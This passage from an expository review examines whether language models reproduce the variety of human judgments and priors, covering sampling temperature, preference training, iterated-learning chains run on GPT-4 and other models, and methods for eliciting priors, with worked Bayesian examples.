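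In Brousse and Radpour's study of *even* and *only*, Llama's ratings varied little and exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of sentence. People rated *even* sentences 2.07 on average and *only* sentences 4.31, a gap of about 2.2 points. Llama rated *even* sentences 1.41 on average and gave every *only* sentence a 5, a gap of about 3.6 points. Because Llama had to answer in whole numbers, it could not have matched the human average of 4.31 by repeating one answer, but a constant 4 would have come closer than 5.

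### What temperature can and cannot do

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, but whether this fixes the lack of variation depends on the probability the model originally gave each answer.

Suppose 60% of people rate something 5 and 40% rate it 4, while a model at temperature 1 favours 5 over 4 by 1,000 to 1. Sampling at temperature T changes the model's odds to their T-th root. At temperature 2 the odds are therefore about 32 to 1, so a batch of 20 runs would usually contain at most one 4. Matching the human odds of 1.5 to 1 would require a temperature of about 17.

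At temperature 17, the model also produces mostly gibberish, because the same rule applies to every token in its vocabulary, including those that aren't ratings. Odds of 1,000 to 1 at temperature 1 become about 1.5 to 1. A trillion is 1,000 to the fourth power, so the odds against a token that was a trillion times less likely than 5 become 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5 to 1. If the vocabulary has 100,000 such tokens, only about one draw in 12,000 is a 4 or a 5.

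Software can prevent this by allowing only valid ratings, but adjusting the temperature still has two limits. First, it divides all the scores by the same number, which never changes their order. If people cluster at 1 and 5 and the model ranks the ratings 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from most to least likely, no temperature will make 1 more common than 3. Second, choosing the right temperature requires knowing how much people disagree, which is unknown for a new case.

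Llama's answers stayed very stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour explain that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution a model already has, so when nearly all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling keeps returning it.

A higher temperature does add variety in word associations. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* tested three models on 490 cue words at four temperatures. It measured how many different first replies each cue received in 100 attempts, and how typical those replies were of people. A typicality score of 2 means the replies were, on average, two standard deviations more common among people than the average human reply to the same cue.

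| Respondent | Temperature | Different replies per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

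No setting matched people on both the variety and the typicality of replies. At temperature 2, Mistral came close to the human number of different replies per cue, but many of them were words that few people would say. Across all the cues, it used more different words than people did, 9,749 compared with 9,175. Qwen's replies stayed typical at every temperature but hardly became more varied. For the cue *beach*, 47% of people said *sand* and the other 53% gave 29 different words, while Qwen at temperature 1 said *sand* every time.

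Adjusting the temperature can still help in favourable conditions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answer survey questions. They scored each model by the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. Treating all the options as equally likely would have scored 0.363. Rescaling GPT-4's answer probabilities with a temperature lowered its score from 0.550 to 0.273, so its probabilities for less favoured options contained information about people. For Llama 3 70B, rescaling only lowered the score from 0.495 to 0.469. The temperature used for Llama was clearly far from the best one, because a high enough temperature makes the options almost equally likely and would have brought the score close to 0.363.

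### Why noise is not disagreement

Even if a model's answers had exactly the human spread at some temperature, they would lack the consistent differences between individuals that human answers show. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again, those who had been above the average the first time tended to be above it again.

If we number a thousand runs of a model and then number a thousand more, run 17 in the second batch has no more in common with run 17 in the first than with any other run, since all of them start from the same prompt. The expected correlation between answers from runs with the same number is therefore zero at every temperature. Raising the temperature increases the random variation in answers but doesn't create lasting differences between runs.

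Only a design that asks each respondent more than once can show whether answers vary because respondents have lasting differences. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used two earlier studies of people as a benchmark. In one, participants picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and later did so again. One person's two choices were generally more alike than the choices of two different people, as one would expect if people have lasting associations of their own. Murthy and colleagues scored this difference at 15.82 for people. They then simulated populations of 150 respondents with small language models, using higher temperatures, personas, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and scrambled versions of such sentences. All the simulated populations scored well below 15.82. Unrelated or scrambled text raised the scores more than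 either personas or temperature did.

The second benchmark used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Two people chosen at random agreed about half the time on a given concept. The simulated respondents agreed about as often or less, so by raw disagreement they were as diverse as people. But they mostly disagreed at random. A clustering method for detecting groups of respondents with different concepts found little sign of such groups among them. In the human data, the same method put the probability of more than one concept at 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

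Run-to-run variation can also come from mistakes. In one CogGym item, a picture shows pirates walking past a treasure map without picking it up, and people infer that the pirates already know where the treasure is (an average of 82 on a scale from 0 to 100). Some runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro read the scene correctly and answered 80 to 85, while others answered 20 to 30. In another item, a man says his laptop cost $51, and respondents rate how likely various prices are. Claude Opus put 90 to 95% on $51 in five of its ten runs and gave every price the same value in the other five. Both items would add to a model's measured variability, even though the split answers don't resemble a difference of opinion between two groups of people.

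### Where the narrow spread comes from

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu considered three explanations for the "correct answer" effect, but had no way to decide between them: the training text, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and changes OpenAI might have made to inputs or outputs. Later work has looked most closely at *preference training*, the part of the further training that rewards answers that people or other AI systems rank highly.

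Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models came from the same base model and only one had preference training. In the colour task, the preference-trained models scored about the same as or lower than their counterparts, except for one pair at some temperatures. In the similarity task, preference training lowered the estimated probability of more than one concept by about 0.08 on average.

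This comparison is the most direct evidence available on the cause because it holds the base model fixed. But the models without preference training also mostly gave less varied answers than people, so preference training can explain only part of the gap. The models were small and are now old, and most of those without preference training had already been trained to follow instructions. The only one without that training gave too many invalid answers to be included, so the study can't show how varied the answers were after pretraining alone.

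Preference training might narrow a model's answers partly because the people ranking them like familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this *typicality bias*. On this account, the narrowing comes from the rankings, so even a perfect training procedure would reproduce it.

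Some algebra shows how a mild taste for the familiar could have a large effect. Preference training usually looks for a model that earns high rewards without straying far from the original. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ *β*)

where *p*(*y*) is its original probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets the penalty for straying. Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators give each a bonus of *α* × log *p*(*y*) for being familiar. The new probabilities are then proportional to *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + *α* ÷ *β*. If the original odds were 60 to 40 and that power is 6, the new odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. A slim majority has become 92%.

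Lowering the temperature also raises odds to a power, so if typicality bias were the only cause, a higher temperature would undo it exactly. GPT-4's improvement after rescaling partly fits this. Qwen's replies to the cue words barely changed between temperatures 0.3 and 2, which suggests either a very strong effect or additional causes.

Not all later training narrows the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and can also move the spread towards a target from either direction. (Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned twins regained most of the human spread in this way, though with a worse individual match.)

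Learning to predict text doesn't by itself lead a model to give a single answer. This weakens the remaining explanation, that models learn from text what the average person thinks and then repeat it. If a model's training text contained a million people's ratings of an action, the model would predict them best by assigning each rating a probability equal to its frequency, and sampling from the model would then reproduce the distribution of human ratings.

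Training on text could still make a model's answers less varied if people's writing is more uniform than their thoughts. Murthy and colleagues noticed that models linked *jealousy* with green and *fame* with gold, while people's associations with abstract words varied more. They suggest, but didn't test, that models rely on common phrases while people also have associations they seldom write down. But for the word *skin*, some models gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who mostly chose lighter tones.

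A test by Wu and colleagues gave no support to the idea that models match average human judgments because they memorized the published results. They showed models the anonymized materials of 175 experiments and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them. How close it came to the right title was not significantly related to how well it matched the human averages in that experiment (a correlation of .108). However, remembering a title is a crude test of remembering the data.

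### Describing disagreement without reproducing it

A model's repeated answers might vary little because it has no information about how much people disagree, or because its answers don't reflect the information it has. Repeated sampling can't distinguish these cases, but asking the model directly how much people disagree can.

Meister and colleagues demonstrate the second case with a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads and asked for one flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the model should give the heads token a probability of 70%. The models' actual probabilities were far off. The models did much better when asked to write out 30 flips or to state the distribution. This makes sense because a model writing a sequence can take its earlier flips into account, but separate runs have no access to one another's results. If heads is the best single guess, every run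 may produce heads.

On the survey questions, the same scoring method gave GPT-4 an error of 0.550 for its token probabilities, 0.278 for a sequence of 30 answers and 0.229 for a stated distribution, such as 25% for option A and 20% for option B. For all five models, the stated distribution was closer to the human one than the sequence was. The sequence's error was larger than the stated distribution's by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Anthropic's Opus model of the time.

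The gap persists in newer models. Wu and colleagues compared ten sampled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with its explicit prediction of how people would answer. They used a distance that runs from 0 to 1. For text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.29 for the sampled answers and 0.11 for the prediction. A random baseline scores 0.28 on average, and two random halves of the human participants are about 0.05 apart. So as a picture of human disagreement, Gemini's sampled answers were no better than chance, while its description was fairly accurate. (Ten answers make a coarse distribution, which accounts for some of the difference.)

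The description was much less accurate for experiments with videos, with a median distance of 0.23. The model seems to lack the knowledge there as well. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty seeing what happens in the videos and tracking moving objects.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, Murthy and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues all examined the answers that models gave. They didn't test whether the models could describe how people differ, so their results don't show that the models lacked information about human disagreement. Xiao and colleagues propose asking models for explicit estimates to see whether the missing viewpoints can be recovered.

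Software can also draw answers at random from a described distribution, which gives a simulated sample roughly the right spread. In *verbalized sampling*, the similar method Zhang and colleagues proposed, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. It's unclear whether the probabilities matter. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o was asked for up to 100 answers and covered 78% of the possibilities when it also had to state probabilities, compared with 76% when it didn't. With a different prompt layout, it covered 87% with probabilities and 93% without. Much of the benefit may come from requesting many answers at once.

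Answers drawn from a description have the same weakness as shuffled twins. They can match the distribution of human answers, but no set of them comes from a particular person, so they can't show who holds which view or whether someone who is strict about one question is also strict about the next.

If ten runs all rate switching off the robot dog at −2, the next run will very likely also give −2, at least with the same wording and order of options. That makes the model easier to predict, but it isn't evidence that people agree. Asking the model what share of people would choose each rating might give a better idea of how much they agree. A member of the public who asks the company's model about the dog will normally get a single sampled answer, even if the model could have estimated how many people would disagree with it.

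## How priors are measured in people and in models

The argument's second premise is that tests reveal the model's prior. A single answer can't reveal it, because the answer also depends on the data. Someone who sees one late bus and still calls the route good may have started out as optimistic as Ana, or may think that good routes are often late. To measure a prior, researchers have to remove the influence of the data. Psychologists do this with iterated learning, which researchers have since applied to language models.

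### A chain of learners

In iterated learning, each learner's answer produces the data for the next learner, much as children pass a whispered message down a line. Each learner takes three steps:

1. Look at some data, *d*.
2. Choose a hypothesis *h* at random, with the probability P(*h* | *d*) that Bayes' rule gives it. Statisticians call this sampling from the *posterior*, the updated distribution.
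3. Generate new data from that hypothesis, with probability P(*d* | *h*), and pass on only those data.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that a long chain of this kind ends up reflecting the learners' prior, whatever data the first learner saw. The paper studies how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

The core of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that at some point in the chain the learner's hypothesis follows the prior, so that each *h* has probability P(*h*). The data this learner passes on then have probability P(*d*), which is the sum of P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) over all hypotheses. If Σ stands for adding up over all possible data, the next learner chooses hypothesis *h* with probability

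Σ P(*h* | *d*) × P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) = P(*h*)

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(*d*). The second holds because the probabilities of all the data that one hypothesis could produce add up to 1. So once the hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, they stay that way. By a general theorem about such chains, the chain approaches this stable distribution from any starting point under fairly mild conditions, mainly that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

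In a chain of people who all share Ana's prior, 90% for a good bus route and 10% for a bad one, each person hears about one morning, decides whether the route is good or bad, and makes up a morning to describe to the next. If the first person is certain that the route is bad, the second will call it bad 25% of the time, the third 13% and the fourth 10.4%. After that the figure stays at about Ana's prior of 10%. A chain of people with Ben's prior would settle at 50%.

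### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that all the learners share one prior. If they don't, the chain may settle on a distribution that matches none of their priors. This is a concern for chains of people, but one language model can fill every place in a chain, so there is only one prior.

The learners must also sample, which means choosing each hypothesis in proportion to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable one. After a late bus, Ana still thinks there is a 69% chance that the route is good. If everyone in her chain chose the likelier option, everyone after the first person would call the route good, and a researcher would conclude that the prior was 100%. If people with a prior of 60% did the same, they would call the route bad after every late bus and good after every punctual one, so the chain would spend half its time on each answer. With these bus routes,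 always choosing the likelier option would make any prior between 20% and 80% look like 50%, and any prior above 80% look like 100%.

Finally, the experiment must generate data in the way the learners expect. In most experiments, a computer turns each answer into the next learner's data, using the researcher's formula for how likely each observation is. *PriorProbe* (2026), a paper on how individuals recognize facial expressions, warns that this formula may differ from the learner's own assumptions and so bias the chain's end point. Suppose Ana thinks good routes are late on only 5% of days, while the computer makes them late on 20%. She will take many of those late buses as signs of a bad route, so her chain settles at 23% for a bad route, although her prior is still 10%.

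### Chains of people

In 2007, psychologists published a test of the proof's prediction on 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. They chose the task of learning how one quantity depends on another, for which earlier experiments had already suggested people's bias. Participants saw a horizontal bar and moved a slider to predict the height of a vertical bar. They were shown the correct height after each of 50 training trials but got no feedback on 50 test trials, half of which used widths new to them. Each participant's test answers became the next participant's training material.

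The students formed 32 chains of nine people. Eight chains began with heights that rose steadily with the widths, eight with heights that fell steadily as the widths increased, eight with a U-shaped relationship and eight with random pairs. By the end, people in 28 of the chains were passing on a rising straight line. These were the eight chains that began with one and 20 of the other 24, which usually reached it within a few generations.

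Of the four exceptions, three ended with a falling line. Two of these had started with a falling line and the third with random pairs. The fourth exception had not settled by the ninth person. Seven other chains passed on a falling line for at least one generation before settling on the rising line.

These results fit a prior that strongly favours rising lines but gives some weight to falling ones. The earlier experiments also support this preference, because people learned rising lines fastest and their first guesses tended to follow them. The chains don't show how much weight falling lines get, because three chains out of 32 is too few for a good estimate and nine generations may not have erased every trace of the starting material. The bias may not be innate, since people could have learned it from years of seeing quantities rise together.

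### Chains of GPT-4 answers

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran the same kind of chain on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The model itself did not change between steps. Each step was a new prompt containing the latest data, and the model's answer determined the data in the next prompt.

One chain concerned how long men live. Each prompt gave a man's current age, and the model predicted what age he might reach. In the example Zhu and Griffiths use to explain the method, the model predicts 65 for a 20-year-old. The computer then draws a new current age at random between 1 and 65, and gets 51. The model predicts 78 for a 51-year-old, the computer draws 32, and the process continues. Each draw gives every age up to the predicted lifespan an equal chance because one might meet a man at any point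 in his life.

They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each topic at temperature 1, and treated the answers at the last step as a sample from GPT-4's prior. The topics covered three kinds of judgment.

**Causal strength.** The model read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 did with it. It then estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions each affect the gene. If the background activates the gene with probability *w*₀ and the protein does so independently with probability *w*₁, the gene is active with probability

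1 − (1 − *w*₀) × (1 − *w*₁)

so strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 give 79%. Another version concerned proteins that switch the gene off. The chains settled after seven or eight steps.

The model saw ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 flips of the same coin. A computer then used that prediction as the coin's bias to generate the next ten flips. Over 12 steps, the predictions spread out towards 0 and 100, forming a U-shaped distribution.

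Besides lifespans, the everyday quantities were the box-office takings and running times of films, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. Some chains settled after two or three steps, but the one for box-office takings needed 11 of its 12 steps.

Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the causal prior they had recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions, which had 8, 16 or 32 fragments per group. They used Bayes' rule to predict the answers from that prior and two others. Under the *uniform* prior, all strengths are equally likely. Under the *sparse and strong* prior, which other researchers had fitted to human judgments, causes are likely to be few but powerful.

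| Prior used for the prediction | Protein activates: correlation | Protein activates: typical error | Protein prevents: correlation | Protein prevents: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the chains | .86 | .19 | .79 | .27 |
| Uniform | .85 | .21 | .72 | .26 |
| Sparse and strong | .79 | .25 | .68 | .29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but its lead over the uniform prior was small. Most of the agreement came from the data in the prompts, which any reasonable learner would follow, so the figures are only weak evidence that the chains had found the right prior. They are also not evidence about people, since they compare GPT-4's answers with predictions of those answers.

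Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's causal priors with people's by eye, because earlier papers had published the human priors only as pictures. They did the same for coin flips and everyday quantities. They judged the causal priors to be closely similar. For everyday quantities, the peaks matched, but the distributions sometimes differed in shape. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate. In the version published in 2025, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors often varied less than the human ones. The priors therefore resemble the moral ratings, which also had the right centre but too little spread.

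Zhu and Griffiths made the kind of inference that the robot dog case requires. After finding that their chains produced results resembling known human priors, they ran chains on three events for which nobody had measured a human prior. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. They suggested that these results probably resemble priors that people hold but have never stated, and that researchers could use them as a first guess. Using them this way assumes that the chains measure a prior at all.

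### A human-looking result without a prior

GPT-4's U-shaped prior for coin flips looks odd because it gives most of the probability to coins that land almost always heads or almost always tails. The prior resembled human results on other subjects. In one experiment, people estimated how often each of two words was used for an object, where it is reasonable to expect one word to dominate. The other comparison was with how often phrases for different probabilities occur in a large collection of British English.

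Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model would produce the same U if it followed a much simpler rule and always repeated the proportion it had just seen. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100, and the computer then flips a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The expected number of heads in the next ten flips is again 3, but the actual number varies by chance and might be 2 or 5. Eventually it will reach 0 or 10 and stay there. After ten tails, for example, the model predicts no heads, so the computer produces only tails from then on.

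Every chain therefore ends at one extreme or the other. The expected number of heads has to stay at its starting value *k* throughout. If a share *p* of the chains ends at 10 heads and the rest at 0, the average at the end is 10 × *p*, so

*p* = *k* ÷ 10

Of the chains that start with 3 heads, 30% end with all heads and 70% end with all tails, regardless of the model's prior about coins.

The speed of the drift also fits. The share of heads multiplied by the share of tails is 0.25 for an even split and 0 at either extreme. Under this habit, the average of that product shrinks by a tenth at each step, leaving 28% of its starting value after 12 steps. Zhu and Griffiths observed this kind of gradual drift towards the extremes, but they list the coin chains as having settled after a single step. If they used the same statistical test as for the causal chains, that could explain the discrepancy,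 because the test mainly detects a shift up or down and would miss answers that spread out evenly in both directions.

The habit is compatible even with a flat prior. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the most probable bias after 3 heads in 10 flips is exactly 30%. A learner with a flat prior who always reports the most probable value would therefore produce the U-shaped distribution, while a learner with the same prior who samples from the posterior would produce a flat one. The chains would make their priors look very different even though they are the same.

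### Varying the starting value

Cui and Yu propose a simple test. A chain that meets the conditions of the proof ends at the same distribution wherever it starts, whereas a chain that repeats proportions does not. They started coin-flip chains from every number of heads between 0 and 10, at temperature 1, with six models from 2024:

| Model | Where the coin-flip chains ended | Same result from every start? |
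|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | No |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Almost always all tails | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | Yes |

GPT-4o mini failed the test. The share of its chains that ended with all heads rose with the starting value, as the formula predicts. The two Claude models passed, and their results are consistent with a belief that most coins are roughly fair. None of the six models failed on lifespans. None repeated the observed value, which would have meant predicting that a 51-year-old man will die at 51.

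Passing the test doesn't prove that a model samples. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave that extreme but not the all-heads extreme, where nearly all of them ended. The result was the same from every starting point, but Cui and Yu attribute it to the procedure rather than to an expectation that coins always land heads. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern with heads and tails reversed.

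The original GPT-4 chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. If GPT-4 tended to repeat proportions, those three groups would have moved toward different mixtures of all heads and all tails, and pooling them would have produced an evenly balanced U-shaped distribution. Analyzing the groups separately would have tested this directly. Cui and Yu tested two other OpenAI models but not this version of GPT-4, so they showed that its U has another possible explanation without establishing that the explanation is correct.

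The chains of Louisiana students do better by this standard, because they began from four very different relationships and mostly ended at the same one. A person who only repeated the training trials would have passed on the U shape or the random pairs.

### How a narrow spread becomes a mistaken prior

A model whose repeated answers hardly vary is unlikely to be a learner that samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model could describe a distribution far better than it could sample from it, as Meister and colleagues had found with their biased coin. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked for a random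 whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of runs. When they told it not to choose 42, it gave 37 in 52% of runs.

Their experiments also narrow down where in training the problem arises. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested distribution. For OLMo 2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, the share was 24% after pretraining. It rose to 32% after fine-tuning on examples, 41% after preference training and 44% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining did not raise the share for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A version with more pretraining, much of it on computer code, scored 17%, compared with 20% for the original and 54% for the version trained to follow instructions. The models people use have had this later training, so they resemble the learners in the proof less than pretrained models do.

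The result from Jang and colleagues, who didn't run any chains, suggests where the spread in a chain could come from. If a model always gives the same answer to the same data, the only randomness in the chain comes from the computer's draws. For example, a rule might answer 78 for any man under 60 and 88 for any man of 60 or over. Because the computer keeps drawing new ages, the chain keeps moving between the two answers, and it gives 88 about 27% of the time from any starting age. The rule would therefore pass the test of varying the starting value. A researcher would report a prior with 73% of its weight on 78 and 27% on 88, although the rule contains no probabilities.

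Cui and Yu concede that a rule without randomness could pass their test, but argue that in practice passing usually points to a specific prior. That is fair for the centre of the distribution, since the rule does contain an expectation that men live to about 80. But the spread depends on which ages the computer draws, so it can't be compared with the spread of human expectations. When GPT-4's measured priors vary less than people's, the model may have a narrower prior or may not be sampling, and the chain alone isn't enough to tell which.

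A more general doubt is whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires. Zhu and Griffiths name as their key assumption that models do, and cite theoretical work that supports it. But *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Falck and colleagues that models violate some properties that Bayesian predictions must have.

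### Measuring a prior without sampled answers

Researchers who have access to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers don't need it to sample. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, start from a way of writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds. Ana's odds of a good route were 9 to 1, and a late bus is four times as likely on a bad route, so her odds afterwards are 9 to 4. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

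log odds of the answer = log odds of the prior + evidence in the prompt + noise

A researcher can read the model's log posterior from its probabilities. If the researcher also knows the strength of the evidence on the same scale, subtracting it leaves the log prior and some noise. Combining results from many prompts reduces the noise.

A model's prior is easiest to measure with a prompt that contains no evidence. Cheng and colleagues used a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and asked small models from Google and Meta how many places the letters in a text had been moved. The texts were random letters, so all 26 answers were equally plausible, and any consistent preference had to come from the model. Every model had clear preferences, which differed between models.

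This approach avoids the assumption about sampling, and Cheng and colleagues don't assume that the model follows Bayes' rule internally. But when a prompt contains evidence, the researcher must specify its strength, and a wrong figure would distort the prior just as the wrong lateness rates distorted Ana's. The cipher experiment also has no human counterpart, so it shows that models have measurable priors but not that they are like ours.

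Another approach measures priors through a series of choices. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used it in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* to test four recent models that accept images: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. For example, an image generator with ten sliders produced two faces that differed in the position of one slider. The model chose the face that looked more trustworthy, and that face was then compared with a new one. They ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each model and each of 23 qualities.

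For the chain to reflect a prior, the model must choose each image with probability proportional to how well it fits. An image that fits twice as well as the alternative should be chosen two thirds of the time. Cherep and colleagues state this assumption, and need it to hold only for images that differ in one slider. A model that always picked the better image would violate the assumption even for those images. Its chain would move towards a favourite face and stay near it, which would make the measured prior far too narrow. This is another form of the sampling problem, though the chain may still identify the favourite face correctly.

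Choices have a practical advantage for a question like the one about the robot dog, because a chain of choices needs only pairs of actions and the question of which is worse. In the lifespan chain, the computer can generate a new age from the answer 78, but it is hard to see what data it should generate from a rating of −2 for switching off the dog.

### How models and people learn functions

A researcher can give a language model a task much like the one with the bars. The prompt contains pairs of numbers, and the model must give the value that goes with a new number, without any further training. Akata and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 this way. They drew functions from *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over whole functions, some yielding smooth curves and others jagged ones. They gave the models up to 49 examples of each function. The models'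 errors were close to those of a statistical method that was given the kind of function in advance, and far below those of a rule that copies the nearest example.

To find the models' inductive bias, the researchers calculated how probable the models' predictions would be for learners that expected different degrees of smoothness. With one input, the predictions of all three model sizes were most probable for the learner that expected the most jagged functions, whereas people seem to favour smooth and predictable ones. With three or four inputs, the models' predictions best fit the learner that expected the smoothest functions.

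The result for one input is weaker than it looks, because a learner that expects jagged functions is less certain of its predictions and so gives more probability to answers far from them. Suppose both learners predict a value of 5, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the jagged one with a standard deviation of 1. If the model answers 5.5, that answer is more than 20,000 times as probable under the jagged learner. Akata and colleagues found the same distortion when they analysed predictions from a learner known to expect smooth functions. After a correction, learners that expect smoother functions fitted the models' predictions better in some cases, but there were still signs of a preference for functions that change over short distances.

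In the study, the models' average error over 200 functions of each kind approaches that of an ideal learner. The researchers collected no human data, so they didn't compare the models with an average human curve or any individual's. Further training on smooth functions made the models' predictions more probable under a smooth prior. This shows that the bias isn't fixed, so a later version of the same model could extrapolate differently.

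In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model differently, to generate examples of what the world is like. They had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, invent about 10,000 pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and 20 data points for each pair. About 75% of the relationships were best described by a straight line, 12% by an exponential curve, 7% by a quadratic and 6% by a wave. The straight lines mostly rose and passed close to zero. The researchers then trained a separate neural network, called ERMI, from scratch on these examples so that it would learn to expect relationships of this kind.

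ERMI's prior resembles the one that emerged from the chains of students. ERMI learned rising lines faster than falling ones, and straight lines better than curves. To test its extrapolation, Jagadish and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which 14 people learned the line *y* = 2.2*x* + 30 from examples in the middle of the range and then made predictions across the whole range. People's estimates were too low for low values of *x*, as if they expected the line to pass through zero, and so were ERMI's. ERMI came closer to the human curve than a similar network trained on a hand-written prior, with an average squared error of 0.0002 compared with 0.0005. But the human curve came from the plot in the original paper, so ERMI matched an average here.

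A second comparison used individual drawings from another earlier experiment, in which 177 people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the function they thought lay behind each. In one version, the points filled only the middle 40% of the plot, so people had to extend the curve beyond them. On a scale from −1 to 1, ERMI's average squared error for these plots was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for the network with the handwritten prior. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.15 and 0.21.

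ERMI makes the same prediction for everyone who sees the same points, so it doesn't match people individually. The comparison shows that ERMI's curve lies closer to people's drawings than the rival curve does, but it can't show whether ERMI's curve looks like any particular person's. Jagadish and colleagues leave individual differences to future work.

They also tried using language models directly as models of human behaviour, and ERMI explained the human data better. So a language model can describe a world in which most relationships are rising straight lines, as people seem to expect, and still predict people's judgments less well than a small network that learned from its description. The deployed system answers the robot dog question itself, so its answers have to reflect a human-looking prior, even if what it writes about the world already does.

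## Whether the average prior is anyone's prior

Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the bus route is bad, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. Their average is 30%, which neither of them believes. The average also doesn't predict their average judgment after new evidence. After one late bus, Ana is at 31% and Ben at 80%, an average of 55%, but someone who had started at 30% would be at 63%.

The argument's third premise, that people hold the average human prior, is therefore false for these two. It might still hold where people have had similar experiences. Psychologists have tested it on everyday quantities that most adults have some idea of, such as how long men live and how long films run, and have disagreed about the results.

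### Predictions that match the world

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as this one: if a friend reads you her favourite line of a poem and says it is line 5, how long is the poem? One group predicted the lengths of poems, the takings of films, men's lifespans and the reigns of pharaohs. The other predicted the running times of films, the baking times of cakes, the careers of members of the US House of Representatives and the time a caller spends on hold. Each student made one prediction per topic, starting from one of five values. (The researchers also asked about marriages, but gave up on the analysis because 52% of the students said that marriages last forever.)

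For each question, Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the students' median answer with the prediction of a Bayesian learner who knows the true distribution, for example the takings of 5,302 films. If a poem has *T* lines and the friend is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance that she picks line *t* is 1 ÷ *T*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible total is then

P(*T* | *t*) ∝ P(*T*) ÷ *T*, for *T* no smaller than *t*

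where ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner's prediction is the median of this distribution. How it depends on *t* varies greatly with the shape of the prior:

- **Bell curve.** Lifespans have a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The prediction stays near 75 for young and middle-aged men, then rises to stay slightly above the man's current age.
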